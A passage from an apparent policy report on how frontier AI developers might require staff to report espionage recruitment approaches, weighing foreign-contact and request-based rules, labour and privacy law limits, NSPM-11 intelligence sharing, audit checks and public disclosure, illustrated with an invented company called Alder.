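| Kriuchkov and the Tesla employee | Reportable by July 2020, when he proposed a visit | Reportable on 3 August, when he described the malware |
| The woman at the Google engineer's gym | Not reportable, as she claimed to be Californian | Not reportable, as she asked only for lunch |
| The criminal who messaged Joe Tidy | Reportable only if he revealed his nationality | Reportable at the first offer |
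| A fake consultancy abroad that wants a harmless paper | Reportable at once | Reportable when it asks for something confidential |
| An engineer's old friend in Seoul | Reportable | Not reportable |

The foreign-contact rule has the advantage of not depending on the employee becoming suspicious. At Alder, the invented AI developer, staff failed to recognise 16 of 40 approaches. If some of those came from people who were openly foreign, the rule would at least give the security team their names, which it could search if the FBI later identified a recruiter.

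Requiring staff to report close foreign contacts would produce a huge number of reports about innocent people. If each of Alder's 1,000 employees had five foreign friends or colleagues close enough to count, the company would receive 5,000 initial reports, compared with the 24 approaches that staff recognised in a year. AI developers would probably receive more than most employers. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad. These researchers would have to report old classmates, co-authors and, unless the company exempted relatives as Sandia does, their parents, while an engineer who grew up and studied in the United States might have nothing to report from one year to the next.

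Foreign employees might also fear the consequences of reporting their contacts. In June 2026 the US government briefly imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, and the company had to suspend its foreign employees' access to them. Employees who remember this may be reluctant to report a friend in Shanghai. The threshold for reporting is also unclear. ClearanceJobs' *Has the Definition of a Reportable Foreign Contact Changed* (2019) points out that the government's test, which is based on bonds of "affection" or "influence", is partly subjective. A company with offices in London and San Francisco would also have to decide who counts as foreign for each employee. Thiergart and colleagues list the screening of non-US citizens and international offices among their unsolved problems.

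A rule that requires staff to report requests intrudes much less on their private lives, and it covers American criminals and business rivals. But it applies late, after the fake consultancy has already paid for a paper or two. A developer can partly compensate by requiring approval for outside work. It can also invite staff to voluntarily mention any contact that feels wrong. The Google engineer's report would have been voluntary under either design.

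For most staff, the narrower duty with those two additions seems better. The case for requiring staff to report foreign ties is stronger for the few who could copy the weights themselves, because the rule would intrude on fewer people's privacy and recruiting one of them could do much more damage.

### Contacts a company has to leave alone

Like spies, regulators may ask engineers for confidential information, and union organisers may ask what everyone earns. Either design could cover both kinds of request, so the rule needs exceptions.

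In the United States, the National Labor Relations Act protects most employees below the rank of supervisor when they organise or discuss pay and conditions with each other. It also forbids employers to spy on union activity, and requiring staff to report their talks with a union organiser would have much the same effect as spying.

Talks with other employers need an exception too. Most leading AI developers have their headquarters in California, which voids contracts that restrain people from practising their profession. It's uncertain whether a court would strike down a duty to report job interviews, because the duty wouldn't ban anyone from leaving. But it would give managers a list of everyone who was thinking of leaving. The word "concealment" needs care, because an honest headhunter will also ask an engineer to keep quiet about an offer. The exception should end when the headhunter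 asks for the current employer's secrets.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not adopt a policy that prevents them from telling the state attorney general or a federal authority about a serious danger to the public or a breach of the law. Older California law protects employees more generally when they report suspected lawbreaking to the government. Requiring employees to tell the company about such reports wouldn't forbid them, but it would expose whistleblowers, which could be enough to keep people silent. Regulators have objected to restrictions short of a ban before. In 2015 the US Securities and Exchange Commission penalised the contractor KBR for threatening to discipline witnesses in internal investigations if they discussed the investigations with outsiders without its lawyers' approval.

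One problem with a foreign-contact rule is that officials at the EU's AI Office are foreign nationals to an American engineer, so he might have to tell his employer that he had discussed the company with its regulator. The EU's whistleblower directive, which the European Commission left intact when it published the chapter, doesn't allow employers to remove its protections by contract.

A contact report also contains personal data about at least two people, one of whom doesn't know the report exists. European data protection law requires a company to have a lawful reason for keeping such a record, to collect no more than it needs, and to delete it when the reason lapses. The law gives extra protection to information about someone's sex life, politics or union membership, which could easily appear in a report about a suspicious romance or a persistent new friend. The person reported may also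 have a right to ask what the company holds about him. There are exceptions, and a company would want to know which ones apply before it gets a request, because the person asking could be a spy. Old records can still be useful, because recruiters sometimes come back after years. A sensible compromise would be to delete reports of contacts that turned out to be innocent fairly quickly and keep the account names of probable recruiters for longer.

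California gives employees privacy rights over their data too. Under another state law, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone's character or background generally has to tell the person, get written permission and offer them a copy of the result. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, complained to senators that nobody should have to share a counterintelligence assessment with its subject, Just Security reports. The law mainly concerns outside investigators, so it shouldn't stop Ruth from reporting a consultancy to her own security team. It might matter if the team then hired a firm to investigate her.

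A company that applied the duty only to staff from particular countries would also risk breaking the law against national-origin discrimination.

A rule that respected these limits could be short. It might tell staff to report anyone outside the company who improperly seeks its confidential information or access to its systems, uses offers or threats to get either, or asks an employee to hide paid work from the company. It would also list what nobody has to report, including job interviews, conversations with a union, and contact with a regulator or a lawyer.

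### Getting people to come forward

Employees who don't know whether to tell a manager, the IT help desk or the legal department may tell nobody. Sandia National Laboratories give staff one number, 321 from a desk phone, to start any report, but staff still have to enter foreign contacts in a separate app. A smaller company could let the person who answers the phone fill in the form.

Sandia normally allows no more than two working days to report an approach. A deadline shows people that the matter is urgent, but it also gives anyone who has missed it a reason to keep quiet. The Tesla employee, whose report led to an arrest, may have taken a day or two longer than Sandia's limit.

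Suppose Ruth has earned $300 from a consultancy and realises three weeks later what it wants. The company should promise not to punish her for reporting late, for the undeclared work or for having been fooled, but it can't promise to overlook the sale of secrets. It may also need to suspend her access while it finds out what she disclosed. It should warn staff of this in advance, because an unexpected suspension would look like a punishment to everyone who heard about it. The European Commission's chapter gives AI developers a similar assurance, since a developer that reports a serious incident under it isn't admitting wrongdoing.

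It would help if the people who took reports didn't also monitor staff. The separation can't be complete, because the investigators need to hear about an employee who may be in trouble, but Ruth would at least know who would see her account and why.

People also want to know whether their report did any good. Google's engineer later heard that the woman at his gym was probably a spy, which presumably made him more likely to report again. SB 53 requires large developers to send monthly updates to employees who use their internal whistleblowing process, and a security team could do the same for contact reports. But it shouldn't share a detailed account of the investigation, which would be very useful to someone like Mallory, who reported his recruiter while hiding his own dealings with him. A prompt acknowledgement, advice on what to do if the contact writes again, and a note when the case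 closes would satisfy most honest employees.

### What NSPM-11 offers

A developer needs another source to learn about approaches its staff don't report, and US intelligence agencies are an obvious one. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, could make it easier to get this information from them. Section 4(c) gave the Secretaries of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to help secure the most advanced AI. The partnerships go through the NSA's AI Security Center and may include sharing threat intelligence, joint exercises in attacking AI systems, help with vetting staff, shared security research, better protection for data centres, and technical support like that given to defence suppliers.

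Every item on that list is optional. The memorandum doesn't require companies or their employees to report contacts, and it doesn't require an agency to warn a company that someone has approached one of its engineers. Section 4(c) doesn't name the FBI's director among the officials who must build the partnerships, although the president addressed the memorandum to him, among others, and the FBI is the agency that Tesla called. The memorandum provides for a classified annex, which may be more specific.

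*AI Security Priorities* recommends giving companies unclassified information about the methods states use against AI laboratory staff. This kind of threat intelligence would help employees recognise an approach, but the security team could not check its log against it. To check the log, the team would need an agency to name a recruiter or a target.

Help with vetting has a similar limitation. Just Security suggests that the government could keep sensitive counterintelligence information to itself and give the company only a recommendation about access. That would protect the agency's sources and avoid some of the friction with California law. But a company that heard only "don't give Ruth access" wouldn't learn whether anyone had tried to recruit her, or whether she should have reported it.

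### What a reviewer could inspect

An outside reviewer would first read the contract containing the rule and its exceptions, then compare the list of people who have signed it with the list of people who can access the model weights. The reviewer could also ask a few employees whom they would call to report an approach, to see whether they had heard of the rule.

A reviewer should next read the log of contact reports. Alder received only 11 reports last year, few enough to read in a morning. A company that required reports of every foreign contact would have thousands, so the reviewer would have to take a sample. If 60 randomly chosen entries contained no mistakes, the true error rate could still be about 5%.

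A reviewer who reads only the log will miss any report that nobody entered. Financial auditors have the same problem with missing transactions, so besides checking ledger entries against receipts, they check that receipts appear in the ledger. Similarly, the reviewer would search the phishing queue for messages that were really recruitment approaches, ask managers what their staff have mentioned to them, and check whether each case had reached the log.

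Response times are easy to measure and fairly hard to dispute. The reviewer could record how long each employee waited for a reply and how long the company took to decide whether to restrict anyone's access. The figures should include open cases, since a team could otherwise improve its average by never closing the slow ones. With the security chief's agreement, the reviewer could also file a dummy report and observe the response. This mildly deceives the staff who handle reports, but it tests them without tempting anyone to commit a crime.

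The most informative check would compare the company's log of reported approaches with the approaches the government already knew about, which could give a rough reporting rate. The company could send its log to an agency without seeing the government's list. The agency would return the number of approaches to the company's staff that it had learned of from other sources, and the number of those employees who had reported first. The agency might refuse, because even a total could reveal that it was watching a particular recruiter. In that case, a reviewer with a clearance could do the comparison on the agency's premises and report only whether the result was satisfactory.

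How much of this is possible depends partly on who the reviewer is. RAND has outlined several ways to check AI developers' security, including a government-enforced regime, a programme that authorises developers for federal use, an industry consortium that certifies its members, and self-regulation with closer government help. A consortium could inspect rules and logs, but it couldn't make the FBI hand over a list.

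The EU's AI Office is better placed than most to ask questions, because signatories to the code send it a report on each model. The report describes their security measures and includes any available reports from outside security reviews, as far as confidentiality allows. Signatories generally update it at least every six months for their most capable models. But the code calls for outside security reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate", so a developer that trusts its own experts may have no outside review to send.

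American incident-reporting laws won't fill the gap. METR's *Frontier AI regulations* lists reporting deadlines of 15 days under SB 53 and 72 hours under New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Under SB 53, unauthorised access to a model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a bribe an employee refused falls far short of the threshold.

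### What the public could see

Some details of reported approaches have to stay private. Publishing the recruiter's questions could identify the employee who answered them, and naming an account under investigation would warn whoever ran it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends that developers give most evidence about insider threats to regulators in confidence, because a malicious insider could exploit the details of a company's defences.

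The rule itself is much less sensitive. The cybersecurity company Trellix has made its *Insider Risk Policy* (2026) public, including a section on reporting, and an AI developer could publish something similar. It could also publish how many staff the duty covers, how many reports they made, how many of those the security team judged to be probable approaches, and the typical response time. The figures would be more credible if the reviewer stated what he had checked.

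However, a foreign service can learn something useful from a small exact count. If it had approached 12 of Alder's engineers and then read that staff had reported three approaches all year, it would know that at least nine of them had kept quiet, and it might try them again. Alder could avoid this by publishing a range, such as "fewer than 20", or by giving the exact number only to its reviewer.
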